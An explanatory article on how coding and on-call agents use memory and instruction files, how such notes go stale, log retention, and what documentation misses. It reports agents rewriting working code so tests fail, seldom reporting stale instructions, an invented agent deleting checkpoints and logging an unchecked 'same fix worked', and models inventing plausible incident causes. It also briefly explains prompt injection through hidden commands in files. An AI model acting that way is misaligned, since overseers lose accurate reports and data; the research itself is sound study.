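Asking a person first should stop some bad entries, but that person is whoever asked the agent the question. An employee in finance may not be able to judge whether a table leaves out logged-out users. The agent may not signal its own doubts, either. Tang told VentureBeat that overconfidence was "a really big problem" and that the model would decide it had the right table and start the analysis. A screenshot from OpenAI shows a banner proposing two lessons and a confirmation that the agent has saved them to global memory. Xu and colleagues don't mention a second reviewer, although employees can report wrong results for the data team to investigate. The reverse mistake, which is less visible, is for an expert to save a correction as a personal memory, so that her colleagues' questions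 keep producing the old error.

Anthropic's team avoids this second problem by sharing one file, but accepts entries before anyone checks them. A wrong diagnosis in lessons.md can then influence the first hypothesis in the next incident, and an engineer may be in a hurry to accept that hypothesis.

Malhotra's agent runs on Claude Tag, Anthropic's product for using Claude in Slack, which has its own memory. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude saves some facts unprompted, such as decisions made in a channel, and anyone in the channel can read or change them. Anthropic recommends reviewing these notes regularly, perhaps weekly, because an entry a few weeks old can name a former owner or describe a convention no longer in use.

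Codex's built-in memory is more private. According to OpenAI's *Memories*, it is off by default. Once an engineer enables it, Codex waits until a session has been idle for a while, then works in the background to turn suitable past sessions into notes on that engineer's computer. OpenAI therefore advises teams to keep any rule that must always apply in AGENTS.md or other shared documents.

Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that searches past sessions for patterns, such as recurring mistakes, and revises the agents' memory. Customers can let it change the memory automatically or review the changes first. A reviewer would have a harder job than OpenAI's users, since a pattern drawn from many sessions is difficult to check without reading at least some of them.

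### From a long session to a short lesson

The invented entry has four lines, while the full log of the 44 missing tests would include the commands Claude ran, the explanations it ruled out and its evidence that turning off the flag was safe. Anthropic describes memory as "a curated note, not a transcript." Some detail has to be cut because every agent that reads the file has to fit it into its context window.

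Information can be lost during a long session when the harness condenses the conversation, so an agent that writes its lesson at the end of a long incident may be working from a summary. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) measured how far this condensing changes an agent's next decisions, compared with decisions based on the complete history. The divergence was 0.149 when the agent had an older summary plus the full text of recent events, 0.233 when the recent events had been folded into the summary, and 0.289 when they were missing. On this measure, summarizing the recent events preserved only about 40% of the benefit of having them in full.

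An agent can damage its lessons further each time it revises them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, using puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples of colored grids. They started with 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without any memory, gave it the correct solutions, and had it update its written lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds, with the lessons in its context window, it solved only about half of the same puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved all 19 puzzles. The model had the correct solutions in both cases, so the repeated updating must have caused the decline.

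In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied how the model was allowed to store what it had learned:

| Method of keeping lessons | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with earlier ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but never edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, with earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

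Editing old lessons and writing new ones with the old ones in view both did harm, presumably because mistakes in the first lessons influenced the later ones. Claude's practice at Anthropic is closest to the second row, since Claude adds entries to a file it read at the start of the investigation. But the percentages don't apply to incidents, because an on-call agent can check a lesson against the live system and Malhotra's team can correct the file.

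One cause that Zhang and colleagues identified is likely to matter in operations too. When the model turned a case into a general lesson, it often dropped the conditions under which the lesson applied. In a simulated household, for example, lessons from one kind of task misled the agent on a similar task in which it had to clean an object before putting it away. The last line of the invented entry also omits its conditions. Checking recent flag changes is a sensible first step if the tests vanished suddenly, but it could waste time if someone had just renamed the folder containing them.

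Summaries also tend to leave out failed attempts, because these weren't part of the fix. The UT Austin slides show why failed attempts can be worth keeping. The course's history file has an entry about the Windows bug in which a command produced a path to a nonexistent folder. The obvious repair, having the build program search upward for the project's main folder, produces the same faulty path. The entry describes that failure as the part worth recording, because someone who didn't know about it could tidy up the working solution and bring the bug back.

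*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that detailed logs are useful even to an agent that can't read them all. The researchers had Claude Code repeatedly redesign the harness of another model that classified texts, and they varied what it could learn about earlier designs. With only the code and the scores, the median accuracy of the designs was 34.6%. Adding written summaries raised it to 34.9%, and giving access to the full logs raised it to 50.0%. The researchers argue that compressed feedback often removes the details needed to trace a failure back to the decision that caused it. The agent used ordinary search commands to find the relevant logs instead of loading them all into its context window, and in the most demanding task it read a median of 82 files per round.

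This suggests keeping both the short lesson and the log behind it. An agent could read the lesson first and open the log if the lesson didn't fit the case. Zhang and colleagues also recommend keeping the raw records as evidence, but accept that these grow without limit and that agents will eventually need some form of summary. Codex partly follows this approach, since its memory files include summaries and supporting evidence from earlier sessions.

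### How long tools keep the logs

Many tools delete logs by default, after which neither agents nor engineers can return to them. The retention periods below come from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's page on the data that Claude Tag stores, OpenAI's *How to archive and delete Codex chats in the ChatGPT app*, GitHub's *Configuring the retention period* and LangChain's *Can I recover deleted traces in LangSmith?*. LangSmith is a service that developers use to record and inspect their agents' runs.

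| Tool | Record | Default period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LangSmith | Agent runs | 14 days, or 400 for runs that someone upgrades |
| Claude Code | Session logs on the user's computer | 30 days, usually longer for sessions in the desktop app |
| GitHub Actions | Logs of automatic builds and tests | 90 days |
| Claude Tag | Logs of sessions in Slack | Until someone deletes them |
| Codex, when signed in to ChatGPT | Chats | Until the user deletes them |

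Companies can change most of these settings. Anthropic hasn't published how long it keeps its own on-call agent's logs, but the log of the missing tests would still exist under Claude Tag's default. Finding it could take some effort, because Claude can list and read a channel's earlier sessions but can't search their full text. The person asking has to supply a date or a topic.

Until 1 October 2026, GitHub kept the results of automatic checks for more than 400 days. Since then, its default 90-day limit has applied to them too. A team that discovers in December that some tests stopped running in August might no longer be able to look up when they last ran.

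Claude Code's automatic cleanup normally removes old session logs but leaves the notes that Claude has saved in its memory. An engineer who doubts a note after six weeks may find that the log of the session it came from has been deleted.

Some users have learned of this default by losing their logs. In July 2026 dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology news site, reported a series of complaints that logs had suddenly disappeared. The developer Simon Willison (2025) had already warned about the "nasty default behavior". He had 379 megabytes of session logs and recommended setting the limit to 99,999 days, or about 274 years.

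Anthropic's stated reason for the 30-day limit is that keeping session logs indefinitely creates security and privacy risks, because they can contain source code and credentials. Claude Code stores the logs as unencrypted text, so if a command prints a password, the password goes into the log. Keeping every log gives a company more evidence about its systems, but it also leaves more secrets for an intruder to find. Under the limit, a team has to choose which logs to save before it knows which lessons will turn out to be wrong.

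According to GitHub, its coding assistant, Copilot, also deletes any stored fact about a project that has gone unused for 28 days, and checks that the current code still supports a fact before using it. Deleting unused facts clears out stale entries, but it would also discard a correct lesson about a failure that happens only twice a year.

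## Whether the files help agents and stay accurate

Companies that make coding agents recommend instruction files, and some developers report that agents work better with them. In 2026 researchers began to test this by giving agents the same tasks with and without a file. They mostly found that the file had little or no effect on whether the agent succeeded.

### Experiments with and without a file

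Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, collected 138 bugs and feature requests from 12 little-known Python projects whose developers had written an instruction file. Each agent tried each task with no file, with the developers' file, and with a file a model generated using the command the agent's maker recommends. An attempt succeeded if its code passed the task's tests.

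| Agent and model | No file | File by a model | File by developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |

On average, the files written by developers raised the success rate by a little over two percentage points, and the files written by models lowered it by about two. Neither difference was statistically significant. On another 300 tasks, from popular projects that had no instruction files, model-written files lowered the success rate by half a percentage point.

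The effect on cost was clearer. Generated files raised the average cost of a task by 20% on the popular projects and 23% on the little-known ones. The developers' files raised the cost of a task from $1.15 to $1.30 for Claude Code and from $0.38 to $0.54 for Codex with GPT-5.2.

Agents cost more to run because they followed the files' instructions. They ran more tests, and they searched and read more of the code. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. When Gloaguen and colleagues cut the testing section from the generated files, GPT-5.2's costs fell by 16% to 21% with no significant change in its success rate. Many files contained an overview of the project, but agents with an overview didn't reach the relevant code any sooner.

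The files saved effort in an experiment on smaller tasks. Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, had Codex redo 124 past changes of at most 100 lines each, taken from 10 projects. With AGENTS.md present, the median running time fell from 99 to 70 seconds. The median number of output tokens, the small pieces of text that a model writes, fell by 17%, although the total including input hardly changed. The researchers didn't test whether the code was correct, but they inspected 50 of the results to check that the agent had made a serious attempt.

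Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tested Claude Code and Codex on up to 17 tasks from three Python projects. The agents worked with the whole AGENTS.md always in the context window, with a folder of documents to consult when needed, or with neither. Claude Code succeeded in 53% to 56% of its attempts and Codex in 53% to 59%, and the file had no detectable effect on either. However, the experiment was small, and Khatri calculates that it would have missed even a 30-percentage-point difference 43% of the time.

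Khatri also examined attempts that had failed only a few tests, where one more fact might have enabled the agent to pass. In one, the agent had to refresh a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that tried again after the login had failed. The agent knew enough about the project but chose the wrong design. None of the near misses Khatri describes happened because the agent lacked a fact that an instruction file could have supplied.

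### Facts that an agent can't find in the code

Gloaguen and colleagues suspected that the generated files mostly repeated documentation that the agents could already read. To check, they deleted the other documentation and example code from the little-known projects and reran the tasks, leaving out Claude Code to save money. Without the other documentation and examples, the generated files improved success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files.

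One of Khatri's projects, a compiler called opshin, has an example of a useful line in its AGENTS.md, a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.7 times per attempt without the file, 2.4 times with the file in context, and 1.7 times with the same text available on demand. The average attempt took 34 minutes instead of 45. These results come from a single agent on a few tasks, and Codex showed no such saving. But the warning plausibly explains the difference, because an agent can't easily tell how slow the tests are without running them.

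OpenAI's rule about the notification fits the same pattern, since the code under review didn't show that another program depended on the name.

A file therefore seems to help when it contains something the agent couldn't find out, or could find out only slowly. Other lines give the agent more to read and do. This doesn't fully explain why Lulla and colleagues measured a saving where Gloaguen and colleagues measured an extra cost. Lulla's team suggests that a description of the project's layout spares the agent some searching, but Gloaguen's team looked for that benefit and didn't find it. The tasks differed in size, and Lulla's team chose only projects whose files described the structure and conventions, so each result may hold for its own kind of task.

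All three experiments used public code. An instruction file for an AI lab's private cluster should help more than these averages suggest, because a model's training data contains less about the cluster. However, no lab seems to have published a controlled comparison. The models in these experiments are several generations old. Newer ones are probably better at finding what is in the code, which would make an overview even less useful.

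None of the experiments tested people, so a high success rate on coding tasks is not evidence that a team understands its own system. If an agent fixes a bug with the help of a file, the file and the code contained enough information for the agent, but the engineer who accepts the fix may be unable to explain either the bug or the system.

### Whether agents obey the files

A useful fact does no good if the agent ignores it. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, measured obedience in real projects. They matched 621 versions of instruction files with commits that agents had made while each version was in force, 6,541 commits in all. Then they proceeded in three steps:

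1. A language model extracted 14,902 possible instructions. The researchers kept the 6,552 that it had classified as explicit, concrete and visible in the finished files. "Run the linter" fails the last condition, because the code doesn't show whether the agent ran it.
2. For each instruction, another model wrote ten small checking programs and ten pairs of invented commits, one that obeyed the instruction and one that didn't. The researchers accepted a program if it judged at least two pairs correctly and another program largely agreed with it. This gave them programs for 4,123 instructions.
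3. They ran each program on the agents' commits that touched the relevant type of file. Only 2,053 instructions had any such commits.

On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the commits it applied to, but they followed 54.4% of instructions every time and never followed another 37.3%. They followed instructions about coding details more often than instructions about testing.

The exact percentages aren't reliable. Half of the instructions had three or fewer relevant commits, and a quarter had only one, so their score had to be 0% or 100%. But even among instructions with at least five commits, 86% had one of those two scores. A more serious problem is that only 71% of the 94 checking programs one researcher inspected worked as intended. The most common mistake was treating an example in the instruction as a literal requirement, so some agents that obeyed the instruction would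 have failed the check. Many programs also reported obedience when they had nothing to check. The researchers tried to filter out these cases, but any that remained would make agents look more obedient than they were.

Even if this result is only roughly right, an engineer who reads the file to learn how a project works could learn rules that its agents have never followed. The code would then differ from what she expects.

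### How a correct statement becomes false

Many false statements in these files begin with an ordinary change to the code, though a new model can also make an instruction obsolete and an attacker can plant a false one. Someone moves a folder or replaces a tool, and the line that describes the old arrangement stays in the file. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) gives two examples. In OpenAI's public repository for Codex, an instruction to keep a document up to date stayed in an AGENTS.md file for 24 days after someone had deleted the document. At the software company Supabase, a skill described the previous version of a programming library for 13 days after the switch to a new one.

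Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, searched instruction files for names that had once matched something in the code but no longer did. Their program flagged at least one such name in 23.0% of 356 public repositories. The true share could be lower, because only 32 of the 50 flagged names they checked by hand were out of date, or higher, because the program missed names that developers had added after the first version of a file.

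*Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) followed 44,732 statements about where things are in a project, all correct when written, and found that about 1% became false each month. At that rate, a file with 20 such statements would gain a false one about every five months. By the end of the study, someone had corrected 61% of the false statements, usually in the same commit that changed the code. Those that weren't corrected quickly tended to remain uncorrected.

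These counts cover only names and locations, which a program can check against the code. They don't include other outdated information, such as an alarm threshold that is no longer sensible, a contact who has moved to another team or a reason that no longer applies. For a team that runs infrastructure, such errors may do more harm than a wrong folder name, and nobody seems to have measured how common they are.

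Two files in the same project can also contradict each other. Dawarich, an open-source program that records where its user has been, has both an AGENTS.md and a CLAUDE.md. AGENTS.md requires Prettier for checking the format of JavaScript code, while CLAUDE.md requires Biome. The choice of tool therefore depends on whether Codex or Claude Code does the work.

The example comes from *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026), a study of 3,387 files from 1,000 repositories. Among the more popular projects that had instruction files, 42% had them in more than one format. The researchers compared 386 pairs of sections on the same topic and judged that 16% of the pairs would lead agents to behave differently. An agent could follow both sections in every pair, and some of the differences may be deliberate, since half of the pairs covered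 different parts of a project.

Shanto and colleagues also found that when AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md coexist, they usually cover nearly the same topics under different headings. An engineer who corrects "Running tests" in one file may therefore not notice that "Test commands" in the other needs the same correction. One person typically makes all the recorded edits to a file, so the team may depend on that person to keep it correct, even though the file was meant to spare them from relying on one engineer's memory. Of the files whose history the researchers examined, 40% had only one recorded edit, though a file that nobody edits may still be accurate.

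### What agents do with a false statement

Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, experimented with real outdated lines from instruction files. One line, in the AGENTS.md of pyflow, a program that analyzes Python code, gave the command for running a group of tests. In July 2026 the tests moved to another folder. The maintainers edited AGENTS.md twice after that but left the old command in place.

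The researchers planted bugs in pyflow and asked Claude Code to fix them, using the models Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. In 78 of 80 runs, the agent used the old folder. Since that folder no longer existed, the documented command ran no tests. Claude Code didn't register an error because the agent had passed the output through a second command to shorten it, and that command succeeded. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the agent's first check of its repair tested nothing.

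The agents usually noticed the error within a few steps and found the right folder. They fixed the bug in 79 of the 80 runs, the same number as with a corrected line. Sonnet needed about 7.8 tool calls per run with the old line and 5.8 with the corrected one. An evaluation of bug fixes alone would not have detected the problem.

A false statement did no damage when the task didn't depend on it. In another project, the file gave an outdated location for a piece of code that none of the tasks required, and no agent went there in 84 runs.

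False statements about how to write code can do more harm. Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file required one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, the file might require `print` for status messages in a project that used a logging library throughout. They asked Claude Code, with Sonnet 5.5, and Codex, with GPT-6 Sol, to add a feature to each project. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but usually still followed the file. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

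Xu and Wu attribute this to how the agent receives each text. The harness presents the instruction file as instructions, while the code arrives as tool output. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that an attacker can't take control of an agent by hiding commands in a file or web page. As a result, the model also ranks an outdated description in the instruction file above the code itself.

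Task design may partly explain why the 90.1% seems inconsistent with the many instructions that agents never followed in the study by Voria and colleagues. Xu and Wu designed every task so that the agent had to choose between the file and the code, with little else to attend to, whereas agents in real projects have longer files and messier tasks. Faulty checking programs also caused some of the apparent failures to follow instructions.

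### From a true note to a wrong repair

An invented example shows how a false note could cause damage that nobody notices at the time. It concerns checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model partway through training. If something goes wrong later, engineers can go back to one and continue from there. In March an on-call agent clears a full disk and saves this lesson:

```
4 Mar: training jobs stopped, disk full on storage pool B.
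Cause: old checkpoints. Fix: deleted those more than 7 days old.
Safe to repeat: the archive has a copy of every checkpoint.
```

Everything in the agents' lessons file is true until June, when an engineer cuts storage costs by having the archive keep only one checkpoint in ten. This makes the file's last line false. The engineer updates the code and its tests, and a colleague approves the change, but neither of them thinks of the lessons file.

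On 9 September the disk fills up again. The agent reads the lesson, finds old checkpoints on pool B just as the note describes, and deletes them. The training jobs restart and the alarm clears. The agent adds an entry:

```
9 Sep: disk full on pool B again. Same cause as 4 Mar.
Same fix worked in 3 minutes.
```

Two entries now recommend the deletion. The agent that wrote the second checked only that the jobs restarted, not that the archive had the copies, so its entry isn't the independent confirmation it appears to be. If the disk fills up again in October, the next agent will have more reason to trust the procedure, and the team may have turned it into a skill by then.

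In mid-September a researcher discovers that a model began to go wrong on 30 August and asks for the checkpoint from 29 August. It no longer exists, and the nearest archived checkpoint is several days older, so the team has to repeat those days of training.

A careful agent might have looked in the archive before deleting, but the note gave it a reason not to. The agent could discover the problem with pyflow's outdated command within the same session, but here the consequences appear after the session ends. The next agent to read the note has no record that the repair went wrong unless somebody adds one.

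### Remedies

The surest remedy is to correct the false line. In the experiments by Mehtiyev and colleagues, no agent used an outdated location when the lines were corrected. Deleting the line worked less well. Without a test command in the file, Sonnet needed as many tool calls as with the wrong one, because it had to work out how to run the tests. In a third project, whose file listed the steps for adding a component, agents went to the old folder in 55 of 80 runs with the outdated line and in 20 of 80 after the researchers removed it. In those 20 runs, the agents guessed the location from the structure of the code.

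The program that Treude and Baltes used can help find lines that need correcting. It can run automatically with every code change and flag names that have disappeared. About a third of its flags were false in their sample, which is tolerable if there are only a few to check. It wouldn't have flagged the note about checkpoints, since the archive and pool B both still exist. The team could have used code to check the assumption instead, for example with a deletion script that skips any checkpoint without an archived copy. That would have prevented the September deletion even if nobody had updated the note.

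Xu and Wu added a sentence to the user's own instruction file, telling the agent to follow the existing code when it conflicts with the documentation and to report each conflict. This remedy doesn't require anyone to find the false line in advance. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. Codex stopped rewriting working code, and all tests passed. Both agents reported conflicts in all 160 runs, which would give a team a list of lines to correct.

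In Xu and Wu's projects, however, the file was always wrong and the code right. Teams also write rules to change what the code does now, as Lopopolo's team did with its golden principles. An agent that followed the sentence would then copy the bad patterns that the rule was meant to eliminate. The sentence also wouldn't help with a note like the one about checkpoints unless the agent happened to open the code for the archive.

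Notes could also have expiry dates, after which someone must confirm or delete them. No published experiment seems to have tested this, and the evidence suggests that a note's age is a poor guide to whether it is still accurate. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) examined 367 instruction files and found that those left unedited through more changes to the project didn't have a higher share of broken references. A six-month limit would have flagged the checkpoint note for review on 4 September, five days before the deletion. By then the note had been false since June, and the review would have helped only if the reviewer had checked how the archive worked.

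It would make more sense to review a note when the code it depends on changes, but this requires a record of that dependency. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends storing each note's source with it. A team could also add a link to the code that makes the note true. The engineer who changed the archive in June would then have received a warning. This is untested engineering advice, and it works only for dependencies that someone thought to record.

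Agents could also do the repairs, but they don't seem to do so unasked. In the 732 runs by Mehtiyev and colleagues, no agent edited an instruction file or suggested correcting the outdated line, though the researchers had asked only for a bug fix. Agents used outdated locations in 133 runs and mentioned the problem in their final report in only 21, so the maintainers would usually not have heard about it. OpenAI has a separate agent for repairing documents, but there seems to be no published measurement of how many false statements it finds or introduces.

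An agent that rewrites a file may also lose part of what the developers meant. Shanto and colleagues had GPT-4o mini generate instruction files and compared 278 sections by hand with what developers had written. The generated text fully preserved the developers' intent in 19% of sections and partly preserved it in 61%, often leaving out individual requirements or conditions. The remaining sections were missing. GPT-4o mini is long outdated and a current model would probably do better, but it still couldn't restore a condition that appears nowhere in the project.

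The corrections that developers already make suggest a simpler habit of updating the notes along with the code. Most of the corrections in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* came in the same commit as the code change, when whoever made the change still knew what had become false. Before merging her work, the engineer who changed the archive could have asked an agent to search every instruction file, skill and memory for statements about archived checkpoints. The search would probably have taken a few minutes if the agent had access to the notes.

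## What the written record leaves out

Even if a team corrected every false statement in its instruction files, skills and memories, the files could still lack much of what its engineers know. Peter Naur argued in 1985 that documentation can never hold all of this knowledge, and Storey's idea of cognitive debt builds on his argument.

### A compiler that changed hands

One of the two cases in *Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) concerns a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Group A had written a good compiler for a programming language. Group B needed one for a slightly extended version of that language, on a different computer, and decided to start from group A's. Under a contract, group A supplied the annotated code, a lot of written discussion of the design, and personal advice.

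Group B worked out how to add the new features and sent its proposals to group A for review. In several major cases, the proposals ignored facilities that the compiler already had and its documentation discussed at length, and instead added patches that would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. Group A's members saw this instantly and suggested simple solutions that fit the existing structure. Later, other programmers in group B's organization took over the compiler without group A's help. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

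Group B was highly motivated and had the relevant pages, but it couldn't recognize that the existing facilities were meant for features like the new ones.

Naur says that group A had a "theory" of the compiler. He takes the term from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom a person with a theory can do something well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can do three things:

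- explain which part of the world each part of the program deals with
- explain why each part is the way it is
- respond well to a request for a change, by seeing how the new need resembles what the program already does

A document can contain many such explanations, but its readers have to judge whether a new situation is similar to one it covers. In Naur's view, people can't reduce these similarities to criteria, any more than they can say what makes two faces or two tunes alike. Rules about when to apply the rules would raise the same problem. New programmers therefore have to work closely with people who already have the theory. Naur calls a program dead once the team that has its theory breaks up, even if the program still produces useful results. He considers it "strictly impossible" to re-establish the theory from the documentation alone.

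Naur's evidence is two cases that he had seen himself or heard about from people involved. The second is a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked on it for years and couldn't think of any further documentation that would help them. Programmers at the sites where it was installed had documentation and guidance, yet they regularly got stuck on points that the first group could easily clear up. Both cases show documents falling short, but Naur's claim that reviving a program's theory from its documentation is "impossible" rests on his philosophical argument about similarity. He goes on to make the weaker claim that such a revival would be costly at best and might produce a different theory.

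Storey describes a team of students who, unlike Group B, had nobody to ask. Seven or eight weeks into building a product, they could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. They blamed messy code, but when she talked it through with them, none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. Everyone who had built the system was still there, but they had lost their theory of it or had never formed one.

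### Knowledge nobody wrote down

Some of what documents lack would be easy to put into words. In the 1980s the anthropologist Julian Orr studied the technicians who repaired Xerox's photocopiers. Stewart Brand's *The Soul of Maintaining a New Machine* retells one of the stories Orr heard them tell each other. A copier kept crashing and showing the error code E053, which indicates a blown circuit breaker. Replacing the parts the manual listed for that code didn't help. The cause was a short circuit in a dicorotron, one of four components that control the electrical fields used in copying. An improved circuit board had changed the fault's symptoms. Two technicians worked on the machine for four hours before it had crashed often enough to display a second code, F066, which pointed to the dicorotrons.

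A single sentence in the manual would have saved them the four hours. It wasn't there because the engineers who designed the copier had written the manual without the field technicians. Orr also criticized the manuals for giving instructions without reasons. Technicians who followed them tried to work out what each test was for.

Xerox's researchers later showed that a company can write down much of this knowledge. In 1991 they demonstrated an AI fault-diagnosis system to some technicians, who replied that it covered only the common faults everyone could already fix. The researchers then built a database called Eureka for the technicians' own tips, each with a problem, a cause and a solution. The on-call agent's lessons at Anthropic have a similar format, but experienced technicians checked every Eureka tip before colleagues could see it. In a French trial, 40 technicians with the database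 had about 10% lower parts costs and 10% shorter repair times than 40 without it. Brand notes that most of what the teams knew about dealing with their customers never got into Eureka, which was a serious omission because customers' misuse caused half of the problems.

People also withhold knowledge on purpose. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to build a TEA laser, a type of gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defense laboratory had announced the first one in 1970. Collins reports that nobody he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, although several had tried. Laboratories learned by visiting one that had a working laser, telephoning it, or exchanging staff. Written sources fell short partly because laboratories were competing. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that a published article contained "never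 enough to enable anyone else to do it." Some scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing.

Omissions from the written record are often unintentional. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes "mismatched salience", in which one scientist doesn't realize what the other needs to be told and the other doesn't know what to ask. They can solve this by watching each other work. Engineers and agents can easily have the same problem.

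### Facts nobody knew mattered

The laser builders also lacked facts that no one could have told them. One laboratory's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, an electrical property that everyone at the time thought was insignificant. A visitor from the Canadian laboratory noticed it only because of his previous experience. Another British group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, but the copy failed and the group gave up without finding out why.

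One laboratory made the opposite mistake and took a detail too seriously. Its source laboratory had supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and given the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which the laboratory found impossible. A second British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and an American one had used lengths of aluminum banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that sharing this information would have saved six months and £2,000.

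An expert may also have a useful habit without knowing that it is useful. A visitor can pick it up by imitation, and neither of them realizes that it matters. Collins's example is Stradivari's varnish, whose importance for his violins people recognized only centuries later. American engineers had a similar surprise with Fogbank, a material used in nuclear warheads.

Suppose an engineer always restarts a cluster's machines in the same order because she learned it that way, and the order happens to prevent a failure that nobody has ever seen. No interview would reveal this. She wouldn't put the order in AGENTS.md, and an agent that summarized her work would probably leave it out. A complete run log would include it, because the log records every command, whether or not anyone thinks it is important. This is a good reason to keep logs even after nobody has an obvious use for them.

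### Knowledge that resists words

Collins's paper on sapphire describes a skill that is harder to write down. A crystal's quality factor, or Q, measures how slowly its vibrations die away. For about 20 years, physicists in Moscow reported Q values for sapphire several times higher than anyone in the West could measure. A group in Glasgow matched them only in 1999, after spending a week in Moscow and twice having a Russian colleague work in its laboratory.

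Some of what the Glasgow physicists learned was simple once they had seen it, such as hanging the crystal on a much shorter thread and pumping out less air for trial runs. But their leader said they had mainly learned patience. They used to accept a value if they got it several times in a morning. Their Russian colleague would go on for days, making tiny changes to the set-up, before he believed such a result.

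It is easy to write "be patient" in an instruction file, but harder to know when to spend another three days on a result and when to accept it. The Russian physicist seems to have learned this from his earlier measurements.

The three gaps call for different remedies:

| Gap | Example | Can a colleague learn it by asking? | Would a run log help? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody wrote it down | E053 can mean a faulty dicorotron | Yes, if she knows what to ask | Yes, if an agent was involved |
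| It resists words | When to distrust a repeated measurement | Only in part | It shows what someone did, but seldom the judgment behind it |
| Nobody knew it mattered | The transformer's inductance | No | Only if something happened to record it |

### A cache failure that looked like a surge in traffic

Alex Palcuie's team at Anthropic keeps Claude running for customers. In March 2026 he gave a talk in London, *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, about using Claude to respond to incidents. He rated Claude superhuman at gathering evidence but did not trust it to interpret the evidence. His main example was a type of failure his team sees often.

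A language model writes its answer one token at a time. For each new token, it needs the results of calculations on all the earlier ones. Those results don't change, so the servers save them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. The cache can take up gigabytes and breaks easily. When it fails, the servers suddenly have to reprocess many prompts from the beginning, which takes computing power that nobody had set aside.

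On Palcuie's graphs, requests roughly double when errors appear, and later the two fall together. The failure had created the extra load, and the team needed to repair the cache. But every time he showed Claude this pattern, it concluded that demand had risen and that the team should add servers. He had corrected Claude "six, seven times." He said a new colleague who read Claude's analysis would immediately believe it.

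The correction is easy to write down. An invented entry in CLAUDE.md might run:

```
If requests and errors jump together, suspect a lost KV cache.
Check the cache before recommending more servers.
```

Palcuie said that Claude handles this situation correctly once CLAUDE.md covers it, but will still confuse correlation with causation "in the other 99 situations." The line gives Claude the meaning of one pattern but doesn't enable it to recognize a different failure in which the apparent cause is again a consequence. For instance, a slow database might make users' programs repeat their requests, and the repeats would look like a surge in demand. This resembles group B's difficulty with the compiler.

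The example doesn't prove that the general skill is impossible to write down. The 99 is a figure of speech, and Palcuie didn't report trying a broader instruction, such as to always ask whether the failure itself could have caused the extra requests. He also said that engineers struggle with the same problem and are quick to blame their latest release. His advantage was that he had seen this outage many times in a year. The team could also write down many of the other cases one at a time, but usually only after getting each one wrong.

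### What Claude doesn't know about a system's past

Palcuie also uses Claude to draft post-mortems. He gives it the incident's Slack channel, a transcript of the video call and a template. He used to hate this work and says Claude is good at the tedious parts. The draft is readable, convincing and about 80% right, but Claude jumps to a single root cause. Incidents usually have several, including the company procedures that let a bad change through.

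He gave a further reason: "Claude doesn't know the history of your system." For example, it doesn't know why the team never tested its database backup. The code might show that there is no test, but it is unlikely to show whether the team forgot, ran out of time, or decided the test was too dangerous to run on a live system. Each of these would call for a different remedy.

Palcuie therefore urged his audience not to share such drafts until a person has reviewed them. He said he had seen unchecked documents spread through a company and cause "a loss of truth." His team now tells Claude to insert a to-do for a human wherever it is unsure, and a post-mortem doesn't become official until someone has dealt with every to-do. The team can then give Claude the checked post-mortems as a reliable history of past incidents.

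This is a good way to uncover unwritten knowledge, especially while the people involved still remember the incident. But it works only where Claude has doubts, and Claude seems to have had none about the cache.

Later research supports the warning. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) tested how well models could determine the causes of cloud failures from incident reports. When the reports contained little context, the models often made up plausible causes. One model correctly identified that file uploads had failed but attributed the failure to a "backend service, API, or database", when the real cause was a changed setting in the load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers. The automatic grading still gave this answer a high score because many of its words matched the correct answer, and a tired reviewer might pass it for the same reason.

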